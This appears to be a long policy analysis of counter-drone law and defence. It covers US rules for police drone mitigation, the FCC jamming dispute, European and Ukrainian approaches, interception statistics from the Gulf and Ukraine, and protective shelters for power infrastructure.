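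Once a drone appears, the officer has to decide whether it is a "credible threat". It is one if a reasonable person with the same training and information would conclude that this particular drone poses a risk the officer can explain. One strong sign may be enough. The rule's examples of signs include flying in closed airspace, approaching the protected site, carrying an unusual attachment and ignoring a warning. Earlier drone flights at the same place can support the judgement but do not justify action on their own.

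The certified officer closest to the situation decides whether to act. A commander may order the officer to hold off but may not order a reluctant officer to act, and the agency may not punish someone who declines in good faith. The officer must choose the least disruptive method that would work, warn the pilot if there is time, and make a reasonable effort to check that the drone is not a known, authorised aircraft. If the method could damage the drone, the officer must also consider whether falling debris or lost communications would do more harm than the drone itself, and must not act if they would.

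World Cup officials expected to have only about 90 seconds to weigh all this, but the officer does not have to call anyone for permission. The agency must tell air traffic controllers within five minutes of switching on the equipment and file a report within 48 hours of bringing a drone down. Knowingly skipping these steps can bring a fine of up to $100,000, although an agency that reports its own first procedural mistake in good faith pays nothing. Most of the delay the rule creates comes in the weeks before an operation, when it does the least harm.

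An autonomous drone fits the definition of a threat reasonably well, since the definition does not require a human pilot. A drone that nobody is flying would also fail to respond to a warning, which counts against the drone. However, the rule requires a certified officer to personally give the command that affects the drone, which seems to rule out automated defences that detect and fire by themselves. This requirement protects other aircraft from a computer's mistakes, but it could seriously limit the defence if several fast drones arrived together.

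The rule is still interim, but it is binding in the meantime. The departments accepted comments until September 4. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published its comments in late October, it treated the final version as still to come.

### The quarrel over jammers

Congress exempted certified officers from six laws, but not from section 333, which bans interfering with radio signals. A fully certified officer could therefore still break the law by switching on a jammer.

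The FCC tried to close this gap on July 2, 2026, the day after the interim rule took effect. Its *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats* summarises four actions. The agency let manufacturers import approved counter-drone equipment and sell it to police before the usual radio certification. It gave state and local agencies temporary permission to transmit on a wide range of frequencies. It declared that officers who jam drones under the SAFER SKIES Act do not violate section 333. It also said that companies with an experimental licence may test jammers on drones they control.

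CTIA, which represents the American wireless industry, asked the FCC on August 3 to reconsider all four of its counter-drone actions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026). Its main legal argument is that a regulator cannot grant an exemption that Congress chose not to grant. The FCC had relied on "derivative immunity", a doctrine that extends the federal government's protection to people who act on its behalf. CTIA answers that local police act on their own behalf under the new law, and that the interim rule describes them that way.

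CTIA's argument fits the text of the law better, because Congress named the laws it was lifting and section 333 is not among them. The FCC can reply that Congress told it to help draw up the list of approved technology, which would be an odd task if police could never use a jammer. That is a reasonable guess about what Congress wanted, but a court might require an explicit exemption.

CTIA also worries that jammers will cut off ordinary phone calls. It wants the FCC to begin with a closely monitored pilot programme. It also asks that police notify or consult the affected networks before deploying a jammer, and that someone be available to shut it off if it causes trouble. The industry has an obvious interest in protecting its networks, but people in a crowded stadium may also need them to call an ambulance.

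The FCC accepted written arguments until September 29. Its permission to transmit lasts only 180 days from July 2, so it expires on December 29, 2026 unless the agency extends it. Police departments therefore face a legal risk in buying jammers that they do not face with nets. The dispute does not affect defence against silent drones.

The ruling on tests may be more useful than it looks, because clearer rules should make independent trials easier to arrange. CTIA objects to this ruling too, arguing that it conflicts with a federal appeals court decision that the ban covers interfering with one's own signals.

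### What private owners still may not do

The new powers belong to police and prison staff. A stadium or power company that jams a drone, takes control of it or knocks it down still risks violating the laws in the table. It also cannot avoid those laws by hiring a contractor. Contractors may maintain a police force's equipment, but they may not operate the part that stops drones or decide that a drone is a threat. The Department of Homeland Security rule bars "turnkey" services, in which a company does the work and the police are involved in name only.

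An owner can watch for drones with cameras, microphones and licensed radar, and can ask a certified police force to prepare a standing plan for the site. A small local force without its own equipment may bring in a certified force from elsewhere under a written agreement. Relying on a certified force is probably the quickest legal way to protect most American plants, but it depends on a trained officer being close enough to help.

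In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) wrote on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce that the interim rule's examples of unrestricted sensors omit radio receivers. They fear this will discourage owners from using receivers that collect only a drone's position, speed and similar data. They also see a contradiction with the FAA's May 2026 proposal on flight restrictions over fixed sites. Owners who apply for a restriction would have to describe drone flights near the site over the previous two years and keep the ability to receive Remote ID broadcasts. Many could not describe those flights without the kind of radio receiver that Homeland Security and Justice may be discouraging.

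The Chamber speaks for companies that want fewer restrictions, and the omission alone does not make every receiver illegal. But the Justice Department's 2020 advisory left the question open, so the uncertainty is real. Clarifying the law would take little effort and would help owners call the police sooner, without letting anyone shoot at drones.

The House text of the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let owners of "covered" sites use the same methods as certified police against a credible threat, after federal training and with approved equipment. Unlike police forces, owners could use contractors. The bill would set aside $250 million in grants over five years, about as much as the World Cup's host states and cities received for a single tournament. The new powers would end on September 30, 2031.

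The Department of Homeland Security would choose the sites, but the bill requires it to include nuclear power stations, key substations, transformer stations and grid control centres. Stadiums, and the hospitals and water works that Senator Cotton wants to protect, would be covered only if the department added them.

The bill would also protect owners from lawsuits and prosecution over authorised action, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This would address European energy companies' fear of liability for a falling drone, but the bill does not set out how a bystander hurt by one would be compensated. It would waive the same six laws as the SAFER SKIES Act and, like that act, would not waive section 333, so a power company that wanted to use a jammer could end up in the same dispute as the police.

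The best argument for the bill is speed. Woods Rogers' *Senate Bill and FAA May Expand Airspace Protection and Counter Drone Options*, another law firm's analysis, warns that even local police might be unable to deal with a drone "before it is too late". Even a camera drone can arrive within a few minutes of being detected, and few power plants can count on a certified officer getting there sooner. Rep. Van Epps, the House sponsor, argues in his office's *Rep. Van Epps Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Critical Infrastructure from Drone Threats* that a strike on one chemical plant, power station or water system could cost lives and do devastating economic damage.

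Cotton introduced the Senate version on April 22, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The House text dates from June. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first. A House subcommittee has scheduled a hearing on drones and infrastructure for December 10, with witnesses from the fuel, gas pipeline and drone industries, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Emerging Drone Threats and the Security of America's Critical Infrastructure*.

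### El Paso and the reasons for limits

Late on February 10, 2026, the FAA announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso, a Texas city on the Mexican border, for ten days. It reopened the airspace the next morning. The Trump administration said at first that Mexican drug cartels' drones had crossed the border. Anonymous officials soon gave news organisations a different explanation. They said Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had been using a counter-drone laser borrowed from the military before the FAA was satisfied that it was safe for passing aircraft. The laser's targets reportedly included at least one party balloon.

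The two accounts may both be partly true, since cartels do fly drones across that border. The laser's operators were federal agents with advanced equipment and some of the broadest counter-drone powers in the country, but they had no agreement with the aviation regulator about when it was safe to fire. As a result, a measure meant to protect an American city helped to shut its airport. About two weeks later, members of Congress said that the military had used a laser in the same part of Texas to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection.

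These mistakes are a good reason to keep the FAA involved. A laser beam that misses a drone keeps going and could dazzle a pilot who is landing an airliner. The FAA told the Government Accountability Office that, as of March 2026, it was still researching how systems for detecting and stopping drones affect the safety of other aircraft.

Vincent (2026) reported in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that federal agencies had signed a broader memorandum in November, after a surge of unauthorised flights over sensitive American sites. It sets up a joint process for evaluating and deploying counter-drone technology while limiting the risk to civil aviation, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). This addresses the weakness El Paso exposed, but it will help only if the agencies consult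 one another before they fire.

Most drones are lawful property. More than a million were registered with the FAA at the end of 2024, including those of journalists, surveyors and rescue teams. Federal law gives the public a right to pass through the airspace, and that right covers a drone flying legally past a power plant. If every plant had armed guards watching the sky, some would probably bring down a surveyor's drone or, worse, fire towards a helicopter.

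Equipment that takes over a drone also raises privacy concerns, because it may capture the drone's video or pick up other people's communications. The interim rule requires police to delete intercepted communications within 180 days unless they need them for a reason such as a criminal case. Police may not use the powers solely to gather evidence, or solely to disrupt people exercising their right to free speech, such as someone filming a demonstration with a drone.

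Some critics wanted firmer guarantees. A statement in the U.S. Senate hearing record argues that state open-records laws should apply to local counter-drone work, so that residents can judge how the police use it. It also calls for a fair procedure and a remedy for bystanders and for people whose drones the police wrongly damage or seize. These measures, like the deletion rules, would hardly slow a defender during an attack, because they apply afterwards. Privacy protections are therefore a weak explanation for slow defences, except for the wiretap laws, which keep some owners from using the sensor that tends to give the earliest warning.

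### Germany, Britain and the European Union

Germany has been more cautious than the United States about who may shoot down drones, mainly because its constitution, the Basic Law, keeps the armed forces out of domestic policing except in narrow circumstances. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would have been killing innocent passengers. That objection does not apply to a drone, which has no passengers, but the limits on using soldiers at home remain.

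The government therefore turned to the police first. In October 2025, days after drones had disrupted Munich airport, the cabinet approved a reform that would allow the federal police to shoot drones down, and sent it to parliament. Energy Daily reported that Germany was joining Britain, France, Romania and Lithuania in widening police powers. The following month the cabinet backed a second change, to the Aviation Security Act, which would let soldiers use force against a drone when the police could not handle it alone and asked for help. Neither proposal would allow private companies to shoot drones down, and neither would have helped at Leipzig, where nobody saw the drone approaching.

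In Britain, the *Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021* lets police constables order someone to land a drone and, in certain cases, search people and vehicles for one. It also made it easier for senior officers to authorise interference with a drone or its signals to prevent serious offences. Deliberate radio interference is otherwise a crime under the *Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006*, including for stadium owners. A bill that the government introduced in early 2026 proposed letting military personnel stop drones that threaten defence sites, but it would not directly protect civilian power stations.

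Ordering a hobbyist to land a drone works well, but an autonomous drone has no pilot to order. The British powers that matter in an autonomous attack are therefore those that let police act on the drone itself.

The European Union lets its member states decide who may shoot down a drone. The European Commission's counter-drone action plan, published in February 2026, is meant to "complement national measures". *EU ups drone cooperation amid hybrid threats* (Joslyn, 2026) described Europe's drone security as patchy. Joint planning could help countries share warnings and equipment, but a utility with plants in several countries still has to learn each country's rules.

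The United States does not yet have an equivalent of the French and Polish laws on operators and guards. But Rugamer and colleagues found that it is still unclear across Europe who has the right to order a response. Utilities have become more insistent as winter approaches. Kristian Ruby, head of the European electricity industry's association, said sabotage could "increasingly" become a practical threat to heating.

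### Ukraine's private air defence

Ukraine has gone further than any of these countries by making companies part of its national air defence. A government decree in November 2025 launched an experimental programme that lets companies running critical infrastructure form their own air-defence groups. The companies supply people to guard their sites, and the state authorises the groups and their weapons.

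The groups work within the air force's command system, through which the military tells them what is in the sky and controls when they may shoot. This is essential in Ukraine because Russian drones, Ukrainian drones and Ukrainian aircraft may all be in the air on the same night, and a guard who fired at every engine noise could easily hit a Ukrainian drone or aircraft.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, announced the programme's first results in March 2026. One company's group in the Kharkiv region had shot down several Russian drones, including Shaheds, and more than a dozen companies had joined by then. This is promising because it shows that a company's employees can learn to do this work and cooperate with an air force. But several drones is very few compared with the thousands that Russia launches each month, and Fedorov did not say how many got past the group, so the figures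 are not enough to judge whether private units protect a site better than soldiers would.

The programme also depends on conditions that most countries lack. Ukraine is under martial law, its people are used to taking shelter, and an unknown drone coming from the east is quite likely to be an attack. An unknown drone over an American suburb is far more likely to be making a delivery or flown by a hobbyist. The link to a central command is the part most worth copying, because it gives private guards much better information than they could gather alone. The American bill includes coordination with the FAA but no comparable system for telling owners in real time which drones are hostile.

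### Whether authority is still the main obstacle

Lack of legal authority was an obstacle for American police until the end of 2025. A trained local officer with a working net gun could have gone to prison for using it on a drone. Congress then removed most of that obstacle in one step, so the months since are a fair but short test of what else police lacked.

The biggest shortage so far is trained people. By July, the FBI had certified about 60 officers, who came from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies. Crenshaw and Roberti call the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck and want the final rule to require more sites. The interim rule already allows the attorney general to approve other federal sites, so more could be added without a new law.

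Even the FBI's planned total of about 1,000 trained officers could staff only about 200 permanent posts around the clock, with one certified operator each. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people, once weekends, leave and sickness are counted. The country has thousands of power plants and many more substations, and staffing those 200 posts would leave no officers for events such as football matches.

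Federal agents at the Mexican border have had some counter-drone powers since 2018. Troy Edgar, the deputy homeland security secretary, told Congress in June that officials had recorded 11,000 drones there since the fiscal year began the previous autumn, IANS reported. He asked for more authority and for a strategy "that's funded".

Private owners have less authority. An electricity company with money, staff and a good radar is still not legally allowed to stop a drone, and an attack could be over before the police arrive. Lack of authority remains an obstacle for these sites, though not the only one. Utility Dive reported that American utilities say they need new tools as well as new permissions, and the body that oversees the grid's reliability has described "growing concern" among them about their ability to protect critical equipment.

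The case for giving owners more authority to stop drones is strongest at a remote power plant. It has a fence, few people nearby and open ground where a drone could fall, so a net or an interceptor would endanger hardly anyone. Lawmakers could first grant this authority at a few such sites, require the owners to report every time they use it, and see how often they make mistakes. Stadium owners have a weaker case, because police are already present at every big game and the NFL has not asked for the authority to bring drones down.

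Wider legal authority would not change the physical problem Mullin described, that a drone without a radio link can be stopped only by force. Over a full stadium, a certified officer may legally use force against an approaching drone only if the drone poses more danger than the debris would. If the drone is clearly attacking, the officer can justify almost anything that might work. But far more often its purpose is unknown, and then the officer may have to let it fly on. Congress could relax this condition, but the debris would still endanger the crowd.

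## What military defences achieved over civilian targets in the Gulf and Ukraine

Soldiers face fewer legal limits than police officers or power companies. In 2026 they defended refineries, airports, power stations and data centres against thousands of drones. According to official figures, they stopped about 95 per cent of the drones in the Gulf. By early December, Ukraine was stopping at least nine in ten of Russia's propeller-driven drones and about four in five of its faster jet-powered ones. The rest still did a lot of damage, and in the Gulf they set oil facilities on fire, killed people in their homes and put much of Amazon's local cloud service out of action for months.

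These are the best available figures on large drone attacks against civilian targets. An ordinary power plant or stadium would probably fare worse, because it has far fewer defences than the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Ukraine.

### Iran's campaign in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states, which host American troops. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 867 drones and 339 missiles launched on March 1, and 190 to 392 a day over the next week. Drones, mostly Shaheds, made up about 71 per cent of the total, and Iran aimed two thirds of them at the UAE.

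The drone counts in the table are official figures up to March 10, taken from *Iranian drone and missile barrages strike Arab states across the region* (2026) by FDD's Long War Journal. The attack counts come from *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) by ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence around the world. They cover attacks by Iran and its allies on non-military infrastructure between February 28 and July 30, including missile attacks.

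| Country | Drones launched at it by March 10 | Share it said it stopped | Attacks on non-military sites by July 30 | Attacks that did damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1,475 | 94% | 49 | 40 |
| Kuwait | 407 | Not given | 43 | 38 |
| Bahrain | Not given (176 shot down) | Not given | 34 | 23 |
| Saudi Arabia | Not given | Not given | 27 | 8 |
| Qatar | 69 | 77% | 11 | 6 |
| Oman | Not given | Not given | 8 | 7 |
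| All six | | | 172 | 122 |

*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), an analysis for the Middle East Institute, reports that by May 6 Iran had launched 5,208 drones, of which 253 hit something, and 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 did. Soliman counts the rest as intercepted, about 95 per cent of the drones and 93 per cent of the missiles. This slightly overstates the interception rate, because some weapons miss without being intercepted. Of the first 186 ballistic missiles that the UAE reported, 13 fell into the sea, according to the Washington Examiner's *Threat from Iranian retaliation strikes spreads across Middle East* (2026).

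Governments at war also want their defences to look effective. Kuwait claimed on March 3 that it had intercepted all 384 drones and 178 missiles sent against it so far. Dubai's police threatened people with at least two years in prison for spreading rumours or anything that contradicted official announcements. Residents who saw a drone get through had a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

### Why most recorded attacks did damage

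ACLED found that 122 of the 172 attacks, or 71 per cent, caused damage or a fire, and that 25 of them killed or injured people. Defenders intercepted another 49, and the remaining one did no harm. Almost half of the attacks were on energy sites, including power and desalination plants, and about a quarter were on airports and ports.

ACLED's figures and the official ones can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The governments counted drones and missiles, while ACLED counted attacks on sites, and an attack with many drones does damage if one of them gets through. If each drone independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attack with 24 drones has a 71 per cent chance of at least one hit.

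Iran did not send two dozen drones at every refinery, so the size of the attacks cannot fully explain the 71 per cent success rate. The bigger reason is probably that ACLED can record an attack on a refinery only if somebody knows the refinery was the target. When a crew shoots down a drone over the sea, nobody may find out where it was going. ACLED's 172 attacks were only about 18 per cent of all Iranian attacks on land in these countries, and the others had military or unspecified targets. Many of the drones that defenders stopped early were presumably heading for civilian sites too, which would make the true success rate much lower than 71 per cent.

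Interception can also cause damage. On March 9, debris from drones that defenders shot down started one fire in an oil zone at Fujairah in the UAE and another at Kuwait's Sabiya power station.

The two sets of figures appear compatible on a rough check. By the official count, 403 drones and missiles had hit something by May 6, which is more than enough to account for ACLED's 122 damaging attacks, most of which happened before then.

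In ACLED's records, Saudi Arabia intercepted a much larger share of attacks than its neighbours did, stopping 18 of 27 while Kuwait stopped five of 43. Geography may explain part of this. On March 9, Saudi crews spent all day shooting down drones that approached the Shaybah oil field over almost empty desert, in groups of up to four. But the Saudi government may also have announced more of its interceptions near named sites, so the figures are at best weak evidence that its defences were more effective.

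The defence also weakened as the war went on. ACLED reports that stocks of interceptor missiles fell, and that the United States reportedly let some projectiles pass when they did not threaten American forces. This is a sensible way to save ammunition, but it means that civilian sites that depend on the army have no guarantee of protection. The fighting has continued on and off since ACLED's count ended. The Associated Press' *United Arab Emirates says it has intercepted Iranian drone* (2026) reported that the UAE intercepted another Iranian drone over its waters at the end of August.

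### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, drones hit two data centres in the UAE that belong to Amazon Web Services, the world's largest provider of cloud computing. Another drone came down near a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon first said only that "objects" had hit a building in the UAE and caused "sparks and fire", according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. It confirmed the next day that the objects were drones.

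The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power. Water from the firefighting caused more damage, Amazon said in a statement that Fortune (2026) published.

Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The attack took out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE at once and impaired one in the neighbouring Bahrain region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because they were designed for the loss of one zone at a time. Storage, databases and computing all suffered large outages.

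Amazon immediately warned that repairs would be slow. On April 30, two months later, it said they would take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). It advised customers to move to other regions and to use remote backups to restore whatever they could not reach. Later strikes caused part of the delay, as Iran hit Amazon's sites in both countries several times during the war, Tom's Hardware reported.

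By March 3 the UAE had stopped 755 of 812 drones, or 93 per cent, and few air forces could have done much better that week. The other 57 got through, and at least two of them disabled most of an Amazon cloud region, disrupting service for its customers.

Soliman is more hopeful, arguing that the interception figures make the defence of data centres "eminently feasible". Gulf states could give each cluster of data centres its own air defences, or they could include data centres in a national system, as they do hospitals and power grids. Soliman points out that national defence tends to cost more and might still not stop enough. The Amazon strikes are a good argument for the first option, since those data centres relied on national defence. But a 95 per cent interception rate makes defence feasible only if the owner can withstand the 5 per cent that get through, and Amazon's design could not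 cope with losing two buildings on the same day.

### Ukraine's results

Ukraine has had years of practice, and its defence has more layers. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists fighter planes and army aviation, surface-to-air missiles, mobile groups, drone operators and electronic warfare, including jamming.

Interceptor drones are the newest of these layers. Pilots steer them like other FPV drones. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2025 that they are too slow to catch missiles but fast enough to catch an ordinary Shahed. Ukrainian officials say the country built more than 100,000 of them in 2025, and it used them on a much larger scale in 2026. Kossov (2026) reported in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that Ukraine stopped 90 per cent of all Russian long-range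 drones in March, up from 80 per cent in December 2025.

Russia responded with jet-powered versions of the Shahed. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened again, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). The paper blames Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee this. In September, Ukraine stopped only about 55 per cent of 2,730 jet drones.

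It has since recovered a good deal. The September and December figures below come from Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. October's come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, and those for the whole of November from Owl Insight's (2026) tally of air force data in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*. The latest weekly figures come from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

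| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped | Drones not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | Not given | About 1,230 jet-powered |
| October | 66% | 89% | 1,614 |
| November | 73% | 89% | 1,137 |
| Late November, one week | 77% | 91% | About 325 |
| Early December | At least 80% | 95 to 100% | Not given |

The monthly totals are not strictly comparable, because October's leaves out decoys and November's covers night-time attacks. The last row comes from what Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters on December 6. His claim about ordinary Shaheds looks slightly optimistic beside the 91 per cent of a week earlier, although that figure also includes other types of drone. All of these numbers come from the Ukrainian military, and nobody outside it can check them fully, but its admission that it missed almost half of the jet drones in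 September makes them more believable.

Part of the recovery depends on F-16 fighters, which no civilian site will ever have. Drapatyi said that F-16s shot down 40 per cent of the jet drones Ukraine brought down, and that missiles for them were running short. He called even 80 per cent "a bloody awful situation" for the air defence forces.

The United Nations counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths in Ukraine in October 2026 than in October 2025. Drones were not the only cause. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) gives that rate for September to November. Ukraine's experience with drones also shows that a high interception rate may not last. It spent a year building a cheap defence that worked, but an engine that made Russian drones faster left much of that defence ineffective in about three months.

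### How many drones get through

The expected number of drones that get past a defence, the leak-through, is easy to calculate:

expected leak-through = number launched × (1 − interception rate)

In February 2026 Ukraine stopped 87 per cent of Russia's drones, and 658 got through, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Russia must therefore have launched about 5,060. If Ukraine had stopped 95 per cent, about 253 would have got through, half as many as at 90 per cent.

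For a stadium, the chance that even one drone gets through matters more than the average. If each drone has the same chance and they do not affect one another, that chance is:

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (interception rate)ⁿ, where n is the number of drones

The table gives the expected leak-through for each attack, with the chance of at least one hit in brackets.

| Interception rate | 1 drone | 10 drones | 100 drones |
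|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 (20%) | 2 (89%) | 20 (almost certain) |
| 90% | 0.1 (10%) | 1 (65%) | 10 (almost certain) |
| 95% | 0.05 (5%) | 0.5 (40%) | 5 (99%) |
| 99% | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (10%) | 1 (63%) |

A defence as good as the official Gulf average would therefore let at least one drone through in about 40 per cent of ten-drone attacks on a stadium. To cut that to 10 per cent, it would have to stop 99 drones in every 100, and neither the Gulf states nor Ukraine has managed that for long.

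These calculations favour the defender in one way, because they ignore saturation and assume that the interception rate stays the same however many drones arrive. Rates also vary from day to day. On March 10 the UAE stopped 26 of 35 drones, or 74 per cent, compared with an average of 94 per cent since the start of the war. The authorities did not explain the difference.

#### Several layers

Defenders add layers because the leaks multiply. Suppose there are three layers, and each stops 60 per cent of the drones that reach it. Out of 100 drones, 40 get past the first layer, 16 past the second and about six past the third:

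100 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4

Three mediocre defences together stop about 94 per cent of drones, close to the rate the Gulf states reported. This is the best argument for buying several cheap systems rather than one excellent one.

The multiplication works only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose all three depend on the same radar, and it misses ten of the 100 drones. No layer can stop those ten, and about six of the other 90 get through as before, so the total is about 16. More layers using the same radar would never bring the total below ten. Adding a different kind of radar would help much more than adding another weapon.

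Jamming and protocol takeover share a weakness of this sort, since both work only against drones that use a radio link. If each independently stopped 80 per cent of hobbyists' drones, only four in 100 would get past both, but every drone flying without a radio link would get through.

Ukraine's defences shared a weakness in their reliance on American satellite services. Restrictions on those services in October exposed the extent of that reliance, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported. Amazon's availability zones, though not part of air defence, also shared a weakness. A fire or power cut in one would not affect the others, but an air raid could reach all of them.

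### What it costs to stop a drone

A Patriot missile, which the United States designed to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles, costs around $4 million. A Ukrainian interceptor drone costs $2,000 to $4,000, and CSIS reports Ukrainian officials' claim that more than 60 per cent of them succeed. The average cost of stopping one drone is the price of a shot divided by its chance of success:

$2,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ $3,300, and $4,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ $6,700

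Even if every Patriot hit its target, it would cost 600 to 1,200 times as much per drone.

| Attacking drones stopped | Cost of the attackers, as Shaheds | With interceptor drones | With Patriots that never miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | $3,300–$6,700 | $4 million |
| 100 | $3.5 million | $330,000–$670,000 | $400 million |
| 1,000 | $35 million | $3.3 million–$6.7 million | $4 billion |

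An interceptor drone stops a Shahed for a tenth to a fifth of the Shahed's price, so Choussat's argument that defenders must spend more than attackers is out of date for Shaheds.

The argument still holds for small drones. A basic FPV drone costs under $500, so stopping it with the same interceptor would cost roughly seven to 13 times as much as the attacker spent. That difference would matter in a long war, but it matters much less to a power company facing one attack, because a transformer is worth far more than either drone.

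The table also leaves out radars, crews and training, which a site has to pay for even if it is never attacked. A single interceptor with a 60 per cent chance of success is not enough. If each attempt has the same independent chance, two attempts raise the total to 84 per cent and four to about 97. Four interceptors cost at most $16,000, less than half the price of a Shahed. The difficulty is detecting the drone early enough to launch all four. That may be possible over a city or a desert against a slow drone from another country, but an FPV drone launched from a few kilometres away would probably arrive before the second attempt.

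Jet drones have shifted the balance again, because most interceptor drones were built for slower targets. Harasym and colleagues write that Ukraine must now refine and mass-produce its new interceptors. Until it does, it will keep using fighter planes and scarce missiles against many of these drones.

### Operation Spider's Web

On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service released small attack drones from trucks close to several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. People flew the drones remotely, and onboard AI guided some of them at the end of their flights. By Ukraine's account, they damaged or destroyed about 40 military aircraft. Outside estimates were lower, but even those made it one of the most costly drone attacks in history. Later that month, Israel also used drones it had smuggled into Iran.

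The interception rates from the Gulf and Ukraine depend heavily on how far the drones had to fly. A Shahed takes just over an hour to fly 200 km. In that time, distant radars can detect it, fighters can take off, and mobile groups can drive to where it will pass. An FPV drone launched from 5 km away arrives in less than two minutes. Russia had a vast border surveillance system, but it gave no useful warning to the bases because the drones that attacked them took off inside the country.

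Drones launched from close to their target avoid all the outer layers of defence. If regional defences stop 80 per cent of drones and a base's own defences stop 60 per cent of the rest, eight in 100 get through, compared with 40 in 100 when the base has only its own defences.

This is the main reason to doubt that civilian sites in peaceful countries could match the Gulf's 95 per cent. Their most likely attackers are already in the country, with small drones that have to be launched nearby. The operation still offers defenders some reassurance, because it took one of the world's most experienced security services about a year and a half to prepare, and people had to acquire the drones, hide them and drive them across Russia. Those steps gave investigators many chances to notice something. A site with no outer air defences has to rely on police and intelligence work for the warning that an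 army would get from distant radar.

### What civilian sites lack

A power company could buy the same radar as an air force and still be far less able to stop an attack, partly because it would have nobody to operate it overnight. CSIS attributes Ukraine's success partly to large numbers of trained operators in specialised units, and Watling and Bronk put the minimum crew for a single point defence at nine to twelve people. At $100,000 a year each, ten people would cost $1 million a year for one site and $1 billion for a thousand. Hiring enough people is realistic for a few dozen vital power plants and airports, once there are enough places to train the crews, but not for every substation.

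**Permission to fire** is harder to obtain. In the Gulf and Ukraine, the authorities could clear other aircraft from the area. Dubai International Airport stopped flights for several hours on March 10 while crews shot at drones and missiles, and Ukraine has had no civilian air traffic since 2022. Even so, Kuwait's air defences misidentified three American F-15E fighters and shot them down. Governments can pay for better information and pass laws that let companies act, as Ukraine did for private air-defence units, but most unknown drones over a country at peace would still be harmless.

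A wealthy country could stock its important sites with interceptor drones fairly quickly, given that Ukraine's army was receiving almost 950 a day by December 2025. It could not do the same with Patriot missiles. The Gulf states are among the richest in the world, and their Patriot stocks still ran down within months. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes that demand from the war with Iran has also limited deliveries to Ukraine. Civilian sites would be last to receive such missiles and should not plan on having them.

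The last difference is how much harm from falling debris people will accept. By March 3, direct hits and debris had together killed three people in the UAE and wounded 68. Governments at war accept some casualties from debris because letting the drones through would be worse, but police at a stadium usually can't be sure that it would be. With more money, defenders can buy better sensors and more interceptors to stop drones further out, but in the middle of a city there are people below almost anywhere they could do so.

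## Shelters, spare parts and repair as an alternative to interception

By October 2025 Ukraine had spent close to a billion dollars on shelters for the largest transformers in its grid, and nearly all the finished shelters had saved the equipment inside. The country still had long power cuts in November 2026, because much of the grid had no shelter and Russia increasingly attacked those parts. Ukraine's experience supports the view that power companies should prepare for drones that get past air defenses, but shelters work mainly for equipment that fits behind a wall, and only once construction is finished.

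### Three levels of protection

A substation changes electricity from one voltage to another. Its most valuable machines are large autotransformers, which are expensive and slow to replace. In October 2022 Russia began mass strikes on the substations of Ukrenergo, the state company that runs Ukraine's high-voltage grid, and caused a nationwide blackout. By summer 2023 the authorities had defined three levels of protection. They assigned 63 substations to Ukrenergo and 22 to the state's Restoration Agency. The prices below come from *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the outlet Business Censor, and are converted at the late-2025 rate of about 42 hryvnias to the dollar.

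| Level | What it consists of | What it should withstand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbags, nets and gabions (wire cages full of stone or sand) | Shrapnel and debris | Low |
| 2 | Reinforced concrete around a large transformer | Direct hits by attack drones, and missile fragments | About $3 million per transformer at Ukrenergo, $5–12 million at the Restoration Agency |
| 3 | A much larger permanent structure | A direct hit by a single missile | About $106 million per substation |

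A substation can cover several dozen hectares, so builders put concrete only around the equipment that is hardest to replace. The Restoration Agency's level 2 contracts averaged about $21 million per substation, a fifth of the price of level 3.

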